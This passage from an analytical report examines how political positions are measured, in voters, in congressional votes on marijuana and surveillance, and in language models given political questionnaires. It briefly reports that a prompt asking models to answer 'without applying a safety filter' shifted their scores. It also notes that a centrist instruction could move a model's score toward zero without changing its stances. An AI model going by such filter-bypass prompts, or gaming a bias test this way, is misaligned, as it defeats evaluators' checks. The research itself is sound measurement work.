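Fowler and colleagues have other evidence that is harder to dismiss. One survey asked people whether they wanted to abolish the minimum wage and whether they wanted to raise it to $15 an hour. Among those whom the model placed on the axis, people near the middle were the most likely to reject both, as expected of moderates. On questions from 2014 that were not used in the estimates, people near the middle also took unpopular positions less often than liberals or conservatives did. Broockman and Lauderdale reply that a yes-or-no question can't identify a moderate view, since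 it puts moderates and extremists on the same side. This criticism is fair for most of the questions, but less so for the minimum wage pair, because two questions about one issue allow for a position in between.

If Fowler and colleagues are right, a chatbot with a score near zero resembles a large group of voters who mostly want policies between those of the two parties. A developer could reasonably call such a chatbot moderate, but could not reasonably say it has no position. If Broockman is right, the score is weak evidence of the chatbot's position on any particular issue, and many voters with the same score would strongly disagree with the chatbot.

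Even the estimates of Fowler and colleagues give limited support for treating a score near the middle as neutral. Their 73% figure includes consistent liberals and conservatives, who are easy to place. Near the middle of the scale, the average probability that a person's views follow the axis was only somewhat above one half in most places, and the probability that they had real views of some other kind was just under one half. A tester who knew only that someone scored near the middle could not say with much confidence which was true of that person.

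### Marijuana: party, age and ideology

Opinion on marijuana is partly partisan. Pew Research Center's *10 facts about Americans and marijuana* (2026) draws on a January 2026 survey of 8,512 US adults. In that survey, 55% favoured legalising the drug for both medical and recreational use, 33% favoured medical use only, and 11% opposed any legal use. The party figures below include independents who lean towards each party.

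| Group | Legal for both uses | Medical use only | Not legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All Democrats** | **67%** | **27%** | **6%** |
| Liberal Democrats | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Conservative and moderate Democrats | 56% | 35% | 8% |
| **All Republicans** | **44%** | **39%** | **16%** |
| Moderate and liberal Republicans | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| Conservative Republicans | 38% | 43% | 19% |

The two parties differ by 23 points on legalisation for both uses. The two wings of the Democratic Party differ slightly more, by 24 points, and the two Republican wings differ by 16. Support is nearly equal in the less ideological wings of the two parties, at 56% and 54%.

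If the parties were the same size, someone who guessed that every Democrat supported full legalisation and every Republican did not would be right about 62% of the time. Someone who guessed that everyone supported it would be right 55% of the time, so knowing a person's party helps only a little. Age matters about as much as party. Support is 63% among adults under 30, 43% among those 65 and over, and 34% among those 75 and over.

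Views on marijuana are still related to the left-right axis. Support for legalisation falls steadily from liberal Democrats to conservative Republicans, with a 42-point gap between those two groups. The axis predicts each group's average view reasonably well but misplaces many of the people in it, including 38% of conservative Republicans. A chatbot that always argued for full legalisation would disagree with a third of Democrats and agree with more than two-fifths of Republicans.

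The result also depends on whether the question covers medical or recreational use. When people who support only medical use are included, 94% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans want marijuana to be legal in some form, which is close to general agreement rather than a split within both parties. YouGov also found the parties closer on medical use (10 points apart) than on recreational use (24 points apart). A test that asked a chatbot only whether marijuana should be "legal" would combine medical use, on which most people agree, with recreational use, on which they don't.

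Most polls suggest that marijuana has become more partisan since about 2022. In Gallup's surveys, Republican support for legal marijuana rose from 29% in 2010 to 55% in 2023, then fell to 40% in November 2025, according to Good Authority's *Republicans are turning against legal marijuana* (2026). Democratic support slipped only from 87% to 85% between 2023 and 2025, according to Cannabis Business Times' *GOP support for cannabis legalization dwindles to 40% under Trump*, so the gap between the parties grew from 32 points to 45. Republican support also fell from 46% in 2022 to 35% in April 2026 in YouGov's polls, and from 48% to 39% over about the same period in polls by Civiqs.

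Pew's figures show the opposite. In January 2024, 72% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans supported legalising marijuana for both medical and recreational use, according to The Marijuana Herald's *Pew Poll Finds 88% of US Adults Support Legalizing Medical and/or Recreational*. That 30-point gap was 7 points wider than in 2026.

Differences in method may explain much of the conflict. Gallup reports independents separately, while Pew groups those who lean towards a party with that party, which usually makes the parties look more alike. Gallup also asks only whether marijuana use should be legal, so people who favour medical use alone have to choose yes or no. In the latest polls, the share of Democrats who tell Gallup it should be legal is 18 points higher than the share who tell Pew they support both medical and recreational use, so many Democrats who favour medical use alone seem to answer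 "legal". Among Republicans, Gallup's figure was 13 points above Pew's in 2023–24 but is now 4 points below it. Perhaps Republican views about recreational use have changed little, while Republicans who favour medical use alone have become less willing to say marijuana should be legal.

Younger Republicans account for much of the decline. Among Republicans under 35, Civiqs found that supporters outnumbered opponents by 35 points in the spring of 2022 but by only 2 points in early 2026. Among Republicans over 50, the gap between supporters and opponents has shrunk by only about 10 points since its 2022 high. As age has come to divide Republicans much less on marijuana, party has become a better guide to people's views.

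Good Authority found the same reversal on same-sex marriage, which 55% of Republicans supported in 2022 and 41% in 2025. The fall on marijuana took about two years. A test designer who chose cross-cutting issues from 2022 polls could now have a partly outdated list.

### Police powers and sentencing

Surveys on the police show why a small left-right gap needs careful interpretation. Fowler and colleagues report public opinion on two criminal justice policies from surveys conducted between 2016 and 2018, before the 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd. They divided people whose views followed the left-right axis into conservative, middle and liberal thirds. The table includes the Paris climate agreement for comparison.

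| Policy | Conservative third in favour | Middle third in favour | Liberal third in favour | Gap between conservatives and liberals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Three strikes" prison sentences for repeat offenders | 95% | 87% | 72% | 23 |
| Body cameras for police officers | 76% | 90% | 93% | 17 |
| Leaving the Paris climate agreement | 97% | 29% | 1% | 96 |

Large majorities of all three groups favoured both the sentencing and body camera policies, and the gaps on these issues were small compared with the one on climate policy.

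Fowler and colleagues count support for three-strikes sentences as conservative and support for body cameras as liberal. Of all respondents, 85% supported the sentences and 88% supported the cameras. If the same people answered both questions, at least 73% supported both. A left-right test made up of these two questions would give them all a score of zero, the same score as the much smaller group who opposed both policies.

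## Votes in legislatures on surveillance and other issues that split parties

Members of Congress vote hundreds of times a year, usually on proposals that they or their staff have studied, so random answers are less of a problem than in surveys of the public. But party leaders choose most of what comes to a vote and press members to vote with the party.

The best-known method for turning these votes into positions is NOMINATE, which the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. Like the ideal point model, it places legislators on a line. For each vote, it finds a cut point, with the predicted yes votes on one side and the predicted no votes on the other. With two dimensions, it places legislators on a map, and a straight line replaces the cut point.

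One dimension correctly predicts more than 80% of all votes in the history of Congress, as Leibon, Pauls and colleagues (2011) note in *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data*. One or two dimensions explain the vast majority of votes except around 1820, when a single party dominated Congress, and in the early 1850s, when the dispute over slavery broke up the existing parties. Poole and Rosenthal interpret the first dimension as support for government intervention in the economy. The second mostly reflects region.

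Region mattered most in the middle of the twentieth century, when southern Democrats often voted with their party on economic questions but against it on civil rights. In February 1964 the House passed the Civil Rights Act by 290 votes to 130, with support from 61% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans. The parties differed by only 19 points, but 90% of members from outside the South voted for the bill, compared with 7% of southerners.

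An accuracy of 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because many votes are lopsided. If a bill passes by 80 votes to 20, someone who guesses that everybody voted yes is also right 80% of the time. Researchers therefore calculate how many of that simple guess's errors a method removes:

error reduction = (votes on the smaller side − wrong predictions) / votes on the smaller side

On a vote of 60 to 40, guessing that every member voted with the majority produces 40 errors, so a method that makes 10 errors removes 75% of them. On the Civil Rights Act, knowing each member's party removes none of the errors, because most members of both parties voted yes. Knowing whether each member came from the South removes 69%.

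### Why votes can look more one-dimensional than opinions

Strong parties can make a second dimension hard to detect in votes. In *Polarization and Ideology*, Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) simulated legislatures whose members had preferences on a known number of dimensions, then applied a standard scaling method to their votes. When the parties were far apart, the results wrongly suggested few dimensions.

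A simple calculation helps to explain this. Suppose that members have views on the economy and on civil liberties, and that the two are unrelated within each party. The parties are the same size, with averages at −m and +m on both dimensions, and members' views vary around their party's average with a standard deviation of s. Across the whole legislature, the correlation between the two views is

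r = m² / (m² + s²)

If m is half as large as s, the correlation is 0.2, and the two dimensions are easy to tell apart. If m is three times as large as s, the correlation is 0.9, and members' positions on a single line will predict most votes. But a member's economic views still don't predict whether they are more or less worried about civil liberties than the rest of their party.

Aldrich and colleagues found that analysing each party separately can help recover the hidden dimensions. They suggest that today's Congress may look one-dimensional because its parties are polarized, not because political disputes have become simpler. Test designers who want to find cross-cutting issues should therefore look for votes that divide members of the same party.

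Party leaders can also prevent such votes. Under the "Hastert rule", an informal practice named after a former Republican Speaker, House leaders bring up a bill only if most of the majority party supports it. Suppose the majority party has 220 members and the other party has 215. A bill supported by 45% of the majority party and 60% of the minority would pass with 228 votes, but under the rule it would never reach the floor. Because the rule can block bills that divide the majority party, roll-call records tend to contain too few votes on issues that split parties.

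Some other methods find more dimensions in the votes that do take place. The economists James Heckman and James Snyder concluded that a full explanation requires at least five. Leibon and colleagues instead start by grouping legislators with similar voting records. They work out how much of each legislator's record these groups account for, subtract it, and look for new groups in what remains. They repeat this until the remainder looks random.

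In the Senate of 2003–04, the first set of groups followed party lines, but the second cut across them. In the Senate of 1963–64, which voted on the Civil Rights Act, even the first set did not fit on a single line. Leibon and colleagues report that their method predicts votes better than NOMINATE and a six-dimensional version of Heckman and Snyder's model, although the method's greater flexibility may explain some of this advantage. They see their results as consistent with the earlier findings that one or two dimensions account for most of the voting and that several weaker ones account for much of the rest.

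### When opposite wings vote the same way

People at opposite ends of the left-right axis sometimes give the same answer for opposite reasons. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, give the example of a survey statement that current enforcement of US immigration law is fine. Moderates will probably agree, but conservatives may disagree because they want stricter enforcement, and liberals because they want fewer deportations.

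Standard ideal point models can't represent this pattern because, in these models, the probability of a given answer either only rises or only falls as people's positions move to the right. This assumption makes sense if members of Congress compare a bill with existing law and choose whichever is closer to their own position. But members at the extremes may reject a bill that moves policy in their direction because it doesn't go far enough.

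Such votes cause errors in a standard model. Suppose a left-wing Democrat joins the Republicans in opposing 15 of 100 Democratic bills because they are too weak, while a moderate Democrat opposes 15 because they go too far. The model counts every vote with the Republicans as a sign of conservatism, so it will tend to place both members to the right of their party. For this reason, NOMINATE placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat from New York, among the more moderate members of her party.

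Duck-Mayr and Montgomery instead use a model that psychologists developed for surveys. It splits yes and no into four responses, according to whether the person is to the left or right of the proposal. Let d be how far the person is to the right of the proposal, negative if they are to its left. As before, b is discrimination, and t controls how wide a range of people will say yes.

| Response | Relative weight |
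|---|---|
| No, from the left | 1 |
| Yes, from the left | e^(b(d + t)) |
| Yes, from the right | e^(b(2d + t)) |
| No, from the right | e^(3bd) |

The probability of a yes is the sum of the two yes weights divided by the sum of all four. If b is 2 and t is 1, someone whose position matches the proposal has an 88% chance of saying yes, and someone two units away in either direction has a 12% chance.

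The model needs only one more number per vote than the standard model, and it gives almost the same results when the two wings don't vote together. But it is harder to estimate, because a no vote may mean that a member is far to the left or far to the right. The software has to use the member's other votes to tell which. A left-wing Democrat, for example, will also support bills that moderates and Republicans both reject as too left-wing. In a working-paper version, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2020) report that the model ranked Ocasio-Cortez and other members of "the squad", a group of left-wing House Democrats, as by far the most liberal members.

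The left and right wings can also vote together because they want the same thing. Gerrish and Blei note that Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat, and Ron Paul, a Texas Republican, both departed from their parties on foreign policy. When the wings oppose a war together, they share an aim, and representing their votes may require a second dimension. They may have no shared aim when they oppose a moderate budget, and Duck-Mayr and Montgomery can represent those votes on a single left-right line.

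The totals for one vote can look the same in both cases, so researchers have to find out what the members wanted. A chatbot test about the war could compare arguments for and against it, but one about the budget would need at least three arguments: one in favour, one that it spends too little and one that it spends too much.

### Surveillance votes in 2013 and 2024

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long. The following month House members Justin Amash, a Republican, and John Conyers, a Democrat, proposed an amendment that would have limited the collection to records of people under investigation.

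The amendment failed by 205 votes to 217. The Week's *The failed Amash amendment and the shifting politics of national security* reports that 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats voted for it, while 134 Republicans and 83 Democrats voted against. House leaders from both parties opposed it.

It was unusual for such a divisive proposal to get a vote. The Nation's *Historic Bipartisan Vote Narrowly Fails to Derail NSA Spying* mentions a suggestion that Republican leaders allowed the vote because they were sure the proposal would fail, but considers this debatable, since the Obama administration sent the NSA's director to lobby against the proposal. LegBranch's *How Can We Explain the Amash Vote to Defund the NSA?* (2013) offers another explanation: a free vote let members of both parties follow opinion in their districts, which could help them win re-election.

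LegBranch also tested whether members' left-right position, distance from the centre, party and length of service predicted their votes. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to support the amendment, and members far from the centre were more likely to support it than moderates. After accounting for these patterns, LegBranch found no separate effect of party or length of service.

Members' views on surveillance also seem to have lasted. Some members had voted in 2001 on the Patriot Act, which the government cited as the basis for the phone programme. Of those who had opposed the act, 85% voted for the amendment, while 65% of those who had supported it voted against. The 2001 vote still helped to predict the vote on the amendment after LegBranch controlled for party and position on the left-right axis, as it should if members had settled views on surveillance that the axis doesn't capture.

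But the two wings were far from fully allied. Daily Kos' *Know your caucuses* (2013) plotted members' votes against their ideology scores and called the pattern "pretty weak". LegBranch also left out first-term members.

The 2024 vote concerned another programme, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US phone and internet companies, without a separate court order for each target. If an American exchanges messages with a target, the agencies collect those too, and the FBI can search the collection for that American's messages without a warrant. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), there were about 350,000 targets in 2025, and FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025.

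In April 2024 the House voted on an amendment to require a warrant for searches of this kind. Its sponsors included Andy Biggs, a conservative Republican, and Pramila Jayapal, a progressive Democrat. The amendment failed on a tied vote of 212 to 212. Roll Call's *House approves surveillance authority reauthorization bill* (2024) describes progressive Democrats and staunch conservatives voting together in favour. Republicans voted 128 to 86 for the amendment, and Democrats voted 126 to 84 against it.

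| Proposal | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Party gap (points) | Errors removed by knowing party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit phone-record collection (2013) | 111 of 194 (57%) | 94 of 228 (41%) | 16 | 14% |
| Require a warrant for searches (2024) | 84 of 210 (40%) | 128 of 214 (60%) | 20 | 20% |

Both gaps are small, but they run in opposite directions. A left-right test that counted support for limits on surveillance as a left-wing answer would have matched the House vote in 2013 but not in 2024. If the test's designer then relabeled that answer as right-wing to match the 2024 vote, a chatbot that consistently argued for limits could appear to have moved from left to right.

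A Democratic administration opposed the limits both times, so the president's party can't explain the reversal. Changes among Republicans probably contributed. Reason reports that Trump's supporters in Congress led the campaign to reform Section 702 because they saw reform as a way to control the FBI and the "deep state", their term for officials they accuse of working against elected leaders. The two amendments also covered different programmes, so some members may have had good reasons to support one and oppose the other.

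### The renewal of Section 702 in 2026

Congress must renew Section 702 periodically. On the day of the tied vote in 2024, the House renewed it for two years with more support from Democrats than from Republicans. When it came up again in 2026, Trump was president and most Democrats opposed renewal.

In April, Republican rebels defeated five-year and 18-month extensions of warrantless surveillance powers (Michigan Public, *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear*, 2026). On April 29, the House passed a three-year extension that added oversight measures but no warrant requirement (Newsday, 2026). The Senate did not accept it, so Congress passed a 45-day extension on April 30. Another short extension failed in the House on June 11, under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority. Only seven Democrats supported it, and 19 Republicans opposed it (DeCamp, *House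 Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026).

The 2026 percentages in this table come from the vote totals and the number of members who broke with their party.

| Vote on renewing Section 702 | Total | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Party gap (points) | Errors removed by knowing party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, two years | 273–147 | 71% | 59% | 12 | 0% |
| April 2026, three years | 235–191 | 20% | 90% | 70 | 66% |
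| June 2026, short extension | 198–218 | 3% | 91% | 88 | 87% |

In just over two years, party went from barely predicting how members voted on renewal to predicting nearly every vote. Many Democrats objected to giving these powers to the Trump administration in particular. According to NOTUS, Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, argued that the April bill relied on the FBI's director, Kash Patel, to act as a check on himself. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who had been a mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily.

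But voting against renewal is different from voting for a warrant requirement. A member could support both the programme and a warrant rule, or oppose renewal only because of who was president. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, said Republican opponents would support the June bill if it required warrants for searches involving US citizens.

The House had no comparable vote on a warrant rule in 2026 because Republican leaders refused to allow one on major reforms, according to *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supports a warrant requirement. *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*, by the Brennan Center, which also advocates reform, criticises leaders for bringing up renewal bills that members couldn't amend. Because leaders controlled which questions came to a vote, the voting record makes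 surveillance look like a dispute between the parties and gives little information about whether each party is still split over warrants.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12. Surveillance continued because a court had approved it in March for one year, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire. The Brennan Center says the approval expires on March 17, 2027.

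Since the midterm elections, the dispute has again divided the Democrats. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the party's senior members on the House and Senate intelligence committees, want to renew the law before the new Congress meets. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, opposes doing so without major reforms. Himes expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702", according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). A Republican senator has proposed attaching renewal to the annual defence bill, but as of November 18 Congress had not decided whether to do so.

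Sledge writes that the warrant question "scrambles traditional partisan divides". If a warrant amendment reaches the floor, the vote will show whether this is still true in the House.

### How the votes compare with public opinion

In 2013, the public and the House split differently by party over the NSA's collection of phone records. In a June poll by the Pew Research Center and *The Washington Post*, 64% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans said the collection was an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. A month later, House Democrats were more likely than House Republicans to vote for restricting it.

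Party supporters' views on surveillance seem to depend partly on who is president. In a January 2006 poll by ABC News and *The Washington Post*, when the Republican George W. Bush was president, about three-quarters of Republicans but little more than a third of Democrats accepted the NSA's monitoring of suspected terrorists' calls and emails without court approval. The 2013 question described a different programme, so the two polls do not measure the change exactly. But a 2023 Pew survey fits the same pattern, with 77% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats worried under Joe Biden about how the government used the data it collected about them.

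These polls suggest that a party gap on surveillance can be temporary. The gap was nearly 40 points in 2006 but 12 in both 2013 and 2023. As with marijuana, a test designer who relied on a single poll could misclassify the issue.

Roll calls are also a poor guide to how many people hold each view, even when members vote as their constituents want. If 55% of voters in every district favoured a warrant requirement and every member followed the local majority, the House would pass it unanimously, although 45% of voters disagreed. Divisions within a party can go unrecorded in the same way. If a state's Republicans were split 52% to 48% on an issue and all its Republican representatives followed the larger group, no Republican vote from that state would reflect the smaller group's view.

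Politicians' views on different issues are also more closely connected than the public's, as Converse found when he compared candidates for Congress with ordinary citizens. An issue on which the House votes along party lines may therefore still divide each party's voters.

An issue that splits both parties in Congress is a better candidate for a test. The split indicates that some politicians in each party have been willing to defend each side in public, although a survey would still have to establish whether voters divide the same way. Test designers can also take questions and arguments from the debates. The 2024 amendment provides a precise question, whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the Section 702 collection for an American's messages. Members of both parties have argued for each answer.

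## Questionnaires and parliamentary votes put to language models

Researchers have asked dozens of language models about surveillance, drugs and civil liberties. But most of these questions are part of long questionnaires that combine the answers with those on other subjects, so the published scores rarely show which side a model took on any one of these issues.

The Political Compass test, online since 2001, is one of the most widely used questionnaires. It scores economic and social views separately, so it would place a model that favours free markets and drug legalisation on the economic right and towards the libertarian end of the social axis. A single left-right scale might place the same model in the centre.

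### How the Political Compass test scores answers

Respondents choose one of four answers to each of 62 statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The test converts the answers into an economic score and a social score by weighted addition, as Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. Both scores run from −10 to 10, and negative numbers mean left-wing on the economic axis and libertarian on the social one. For each axis,

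score = c + w₁(a₁) + w₂(a₂) + … + w₆₂(a₆₂)

where aⱼ is the answer to statement j, wⱼ(aⱼ) is the number of points that this answer adds or subtracts, and c is a constant.

Feng and colleagues gave the test to 14 language models and some of their variants. The models' scores averaged 2.97 points from the centre on the social axis but only 0.87 on the economic axis, so a purely economic left-right test would have missed most of the lean.

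The test's creators have not published the points for each answer. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked them out by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and finding the points that best fit the resulting scores. On 50 sets they had held back, their reconstructed scoring was typically off by 0.003 points. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score and 43 affect the social score. The remaining statement, about monopolies, affects neither.

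Each statement has little influence on the social score because the score depends on so many of them. Changing one answer from one extreme to the other moves the social score by 0.47 points on average, compared with 1.11 points for a statement on the economic axis.

### Where the answers about surveillance go

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists all 62 of the test's statements. One is that "only wrongdoers need to be worried" about official surveillance, another is that counter-terrorism has curbed civil liberties too much, and a third is that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime. The test adds up the answers to these statements with answers about spanking children, sex outside marriage, religious schooling, abstract art and astrology.

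If a model's answers to both surveillance statements changed from most opposed to surveillance to most supportive, its social score would rise by about 0.9 points. The 26 models in the main part of Sakhawat and colleagues' study had an average social score of −4.3, so a typical model could reverse its position on surveillance and still look clearly libertarian. Someone who saw only the scores could not distinguish this reversal from a shift to slightly stricter views on parenting and sex.

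Sakhawat and colleagues also used SapplyValues and 8values, two similar online quizzes with more axes. The table shows the number of statements about surveillance, compulsory identity documents, or giving up liberties for safety.

| Test | Statements | Axes | Surveillance and civil liberties | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | 62 | Economic, social | 2 of 43 on the social axis | Social axis |
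| SapplyValues | 46 | Economic, authority, cultural | 4 of 15 on the authority axis | Cultural axis |
| 8values | 70 | Economic, diplomatic, civil, societal | 2 of 14 on the civil axis | Civil axis |

The civil axis of 8values comes closest to the liberty dimension in the earlier example of Model B, the invented model that always favours liberty. This axis combines surveillance with drug use, gun ownership and assisted suicide, while religion and sex are on a different axis. The Political Compass test has no questions about guns.

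But extra axes don't remove the problem. A model that supported legal drugs and wide surveillance powers could score near the middle of the civil axis because its answers would cancel out. Quizzes also classify drug policy differently, with SapplyValues treating a drug ban as a cultural question and 8values treating drug laws as a question of liberty. A model that switched to favouring a ban would therefore score as more conservative on SapplyValues and more authoritarian on 8values.

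### Does the social axis measure attitudes to authority?

Sakhawat and colleagues gave each of the three tests to 26 models ten times. They also gave the tests to a second group of seven models, using ten different wordings of the instruction. The study counts 33 models in total, although Gemini 2.5 Flash is in both groups. On the Political Compass test, 25 of the 26 models were in the left-libertarian quarter of the map. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was economically left-wing and slightly authoritarian.

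The tests' economic results matched closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9 between the Political Compass economic score and those of the other two tests. Their results on the social axis matched much less closely. In the table, Sakhawat and colleagues adjusted the signs so that scales meant to measure related views point the same way.

| Scale compared with the Political Compass social score | Correlation |
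|---|---|
| SapplyValues, cultural progressivism | 0.72 |
| SapplyValues, authority | 0.03 |
| 8values, civil liberty | 0.74 |
| 8values, societal progress | 0.64 |

Sakhawat and colleagues emphasise the first two rows and conclude that when language models take the Political Compass test, the social axis reflects cultural progressivism more than attitudes to authority. If so, a "libertarian" score may mostly reflect a model's liberal views on sex, gender and religion, and may be weak evidence of its position on police or surveillance powers.

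The third row weakens this conclusion. The Political Compass social score matched the 8values measure of civil liberty at least as well as it matched progressivism. The average scores of the other 26 models show the same pattern, with a correlation of about 0.8 between the social score and civil liberty. The SapplyValues authority scale is inconsistent with both other tests, so that scale may be the problem.

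The two tests can give the same model opposite results. GPT-4.1 scored −5.4 on the Political Compass social axis, which is strongly libertarian, but +2.1 on the SapplyValues authority axis, which is mildly authoritarian. SapplyValues placed 21 of the 26 models on the authoritarian side. One possible reason is that some of its statements are about the size of government, such as one that the state should provide only emergency services and law enforcement. Disagreeing with that statement can reflect left-wing support for public health care, but it would make a model's score more authoritarian.

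The three tests therefore don't measure a single attitude to authority, and a model's result depends on which questions the designer grouped together. Sakhawat and colleagues report results by axis, not by issue. They have released their code and data, so another researcher may be able to extract the answers on surveillance. However, each test has only two to four statements on that subject, too few for a reliable score.

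They also argue for using more dimensions because the models formed clearer groups on the four axes of 8values than on the two axes of the Political Compass. Their measure, the silhouette score, compares how close each model is to its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group. With two groups, the score was 0.42 on four axes and 0.34 on two, but with any number of groups from three to nine, the score was higher on two axes. This is weak evidence for four axes. Clear groups are also a poor guide to how many axes a test needs, since models could disagree about surveillance without forming separate groups.

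### Wording, language and answer format

Scores can also depend on how the tester asks the questions. Sakhawat and colleagues cite *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) for the finding that small changes in wording, and restrictions on how a model may answer, could produce different Political Compass scores.

Debevc and colleagues measured these effects in eight models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. They used 14 languages and varied the introduction, the instructions, the order of the options and the answer labels, among other things. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so for each model setup they chose 300 combinations that covered each factor evenly.

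They divide the variance of a score into two parts:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

Here C is the score and s is the way of asking. The first part is the model's own uncertainty, or how much its score varies when the way of asking stays the same. The second is how much its average score changes between ways of asking. To get consistent results, testers often lower a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are. Debevc and colleagues found that in the more capable models, lowering it reduced the first part but increased the second, so the total stayed about the same.

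Changing the language often moved a score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, almost as much as a complete reversal on both surveillance statements. A small difference between two models' social scores could therefore come from the test language, a real disagreement about surveillance, or neither.

Some wordings had much larger effects. One introduction told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, this introduction was associated with scores 0.6 to 3.1 points more authoritarian in all 12 model variants. Agreement that a one-party state avoids delays to progress rose by more than one step on the four-step scale. Debevc and colleagues found this rise by examining individual statements, but they don't single out the statements on surveillance or marijuana in their main results.

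The answer format also affects scores. A model that ignored the statements and always chose the first option could get a social score more than four points from the centre. Debevc and colleagues therefore reversed the options and their labels in different combinations and averaged the results, so that a model choosing by position would score zero.

This correction makes a score of zero harder to interpret. The smallest Gemma model scored close to the centre on both axes, but its answers pointed in the left-wing or libertarian direction only half the time, as random answers would, so it resembled a survey respondent with no settled views rather than a moderate.

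The largest Gemma model had a clear lean, giving libertarian answers on about 70% of the social statements after an adjustment for how many statements point each way. It must still have given authoritarian answers on many of the others, and the social score doesn't show whether those concerned surveillance, punishment or family life.

Debevc and colleagues also told the models to answer as a centrist. The largest Gemma model then chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 26% of the social statements, down from 57%. But 71% of its answers were still in the libertarian direction, compared with 70% before. A developer could use such an instruction to bring a model's score closer to zero without changing which side the model takes on most issues.

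The models were also poor at combining left-wing economics with support for authority. When Debevc and colleagues told them to answer as an authoritarian left-winger, an average of about 74% of the seven larger models' economic answers were left-wing, but only 48% of their social answers were authoritarian. One Gemma model, for example, rejected harsher punishment, citing poverty and inequality as causes of crime. The test scores economic and social views on separate axes, but a model's answers on the two may be linked.

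Sakhawat and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they tested seven models. Differences between models explained at least 90% of the variation on most axes, while the wording of the instruction usually explained less than 2%. But they used very similar wordings, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "State your opinion on the following proposition", and didn't vary the language or the answer format. The percentages also depend on which models they compared. Because they included models whose answers differed widely, a shift of half a point was a small part of the total variation, even if it would matter to someone comparing two similar models.

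The SapplyValues authority axis, which has the most statements about surveillance, was the least stable in their test. Differences between models explained only 73% of the variation on that axis.

### Do questionnaire scores predict behaviour on other tasks?

A slant on a questionnaire matters more if it affects other things a model does. Sakhawat and colleagues asked their 26 models to rate the political bias of 1,063 news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). They compared the ratings with labels from Ground News, a website that combines three organisations' assessments of news outlets. On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points to the left of their labels.

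The models' questionnaire scores did not significantly predict their errors. For instance, a model's economic position had almost no relation to how accurately it rated articles from right-leaning outlets. More culturally progressive models tended to have a smaller gap between their errors on far-right and far-left articles, but this result was not quite statistically significant.

The study could easily have missed a real link, because with one data point for each of 26 models, a simple correlation has to be about 0.39 or higher to be statistically significant. None of the calculations used a score for authority or civil liberties, and the labels run along a single left-right axis, so a model that consistently favoured surveillance could have rated every article correctly. The result is therefore weak evidence of how such a model would summarise a court ruling on phone data or help someone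 write to their representative.

Other experiments suggest that the link depends on how a model got its political position. Feng and colleagues gave the same language model extra training on left-leaning or right-leaning text, then used the versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. Their overall accuracy was similar, but they differed in how well they detected hate speech against particular groups and misinformation from particular news sources. Debevc and colleagues instead told models to adopt a political role. This could move a questionnaire score by several points, but it only modestly changed how likely the models were to label a text as hate speech.

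### Votes on parliamentary motions

Questionnaires contain a few dozen statements that their designers chose. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) instead asked models to vote on thousands of real proposals.

| Parliament | Period | Proposals | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 |
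| Norway | 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 |
| Spain | 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 |

They tested eight general models, most of them small and now old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. They also tested one model designed for Norwegian and one for Spanish. Each model saw only the text of the action proposed, without the arguments for it, and voted for or against. In the Spanish test it could also abstain.

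Chen and colleagues compared the models with the parties using positions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties. The survey has an economic left-right axis and a cultural axis called GAL-TAN, which runs from "green, alternative, libertarian" to "traditional, authoritarian, nationalist". The cultural axis includes immigration, civil liberties and cultural values.

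Chen and colleagues then looked for weights that would turn a party's votes into its position on each axis:

position = c + b₁·v₁ + b₂·v₂ + … + bₙ·vₙ

where vⱼ is 1 for a vote in favour of proposal j and −1 for a vote against, bⱼ is the proposal's weight, and c is a constant. They chose the weights with partial least squares, a method that looks for patterns in the votes that vary together with the experts' ratings. Applying the same weights to a model's votes gives it a place on the parties' map.

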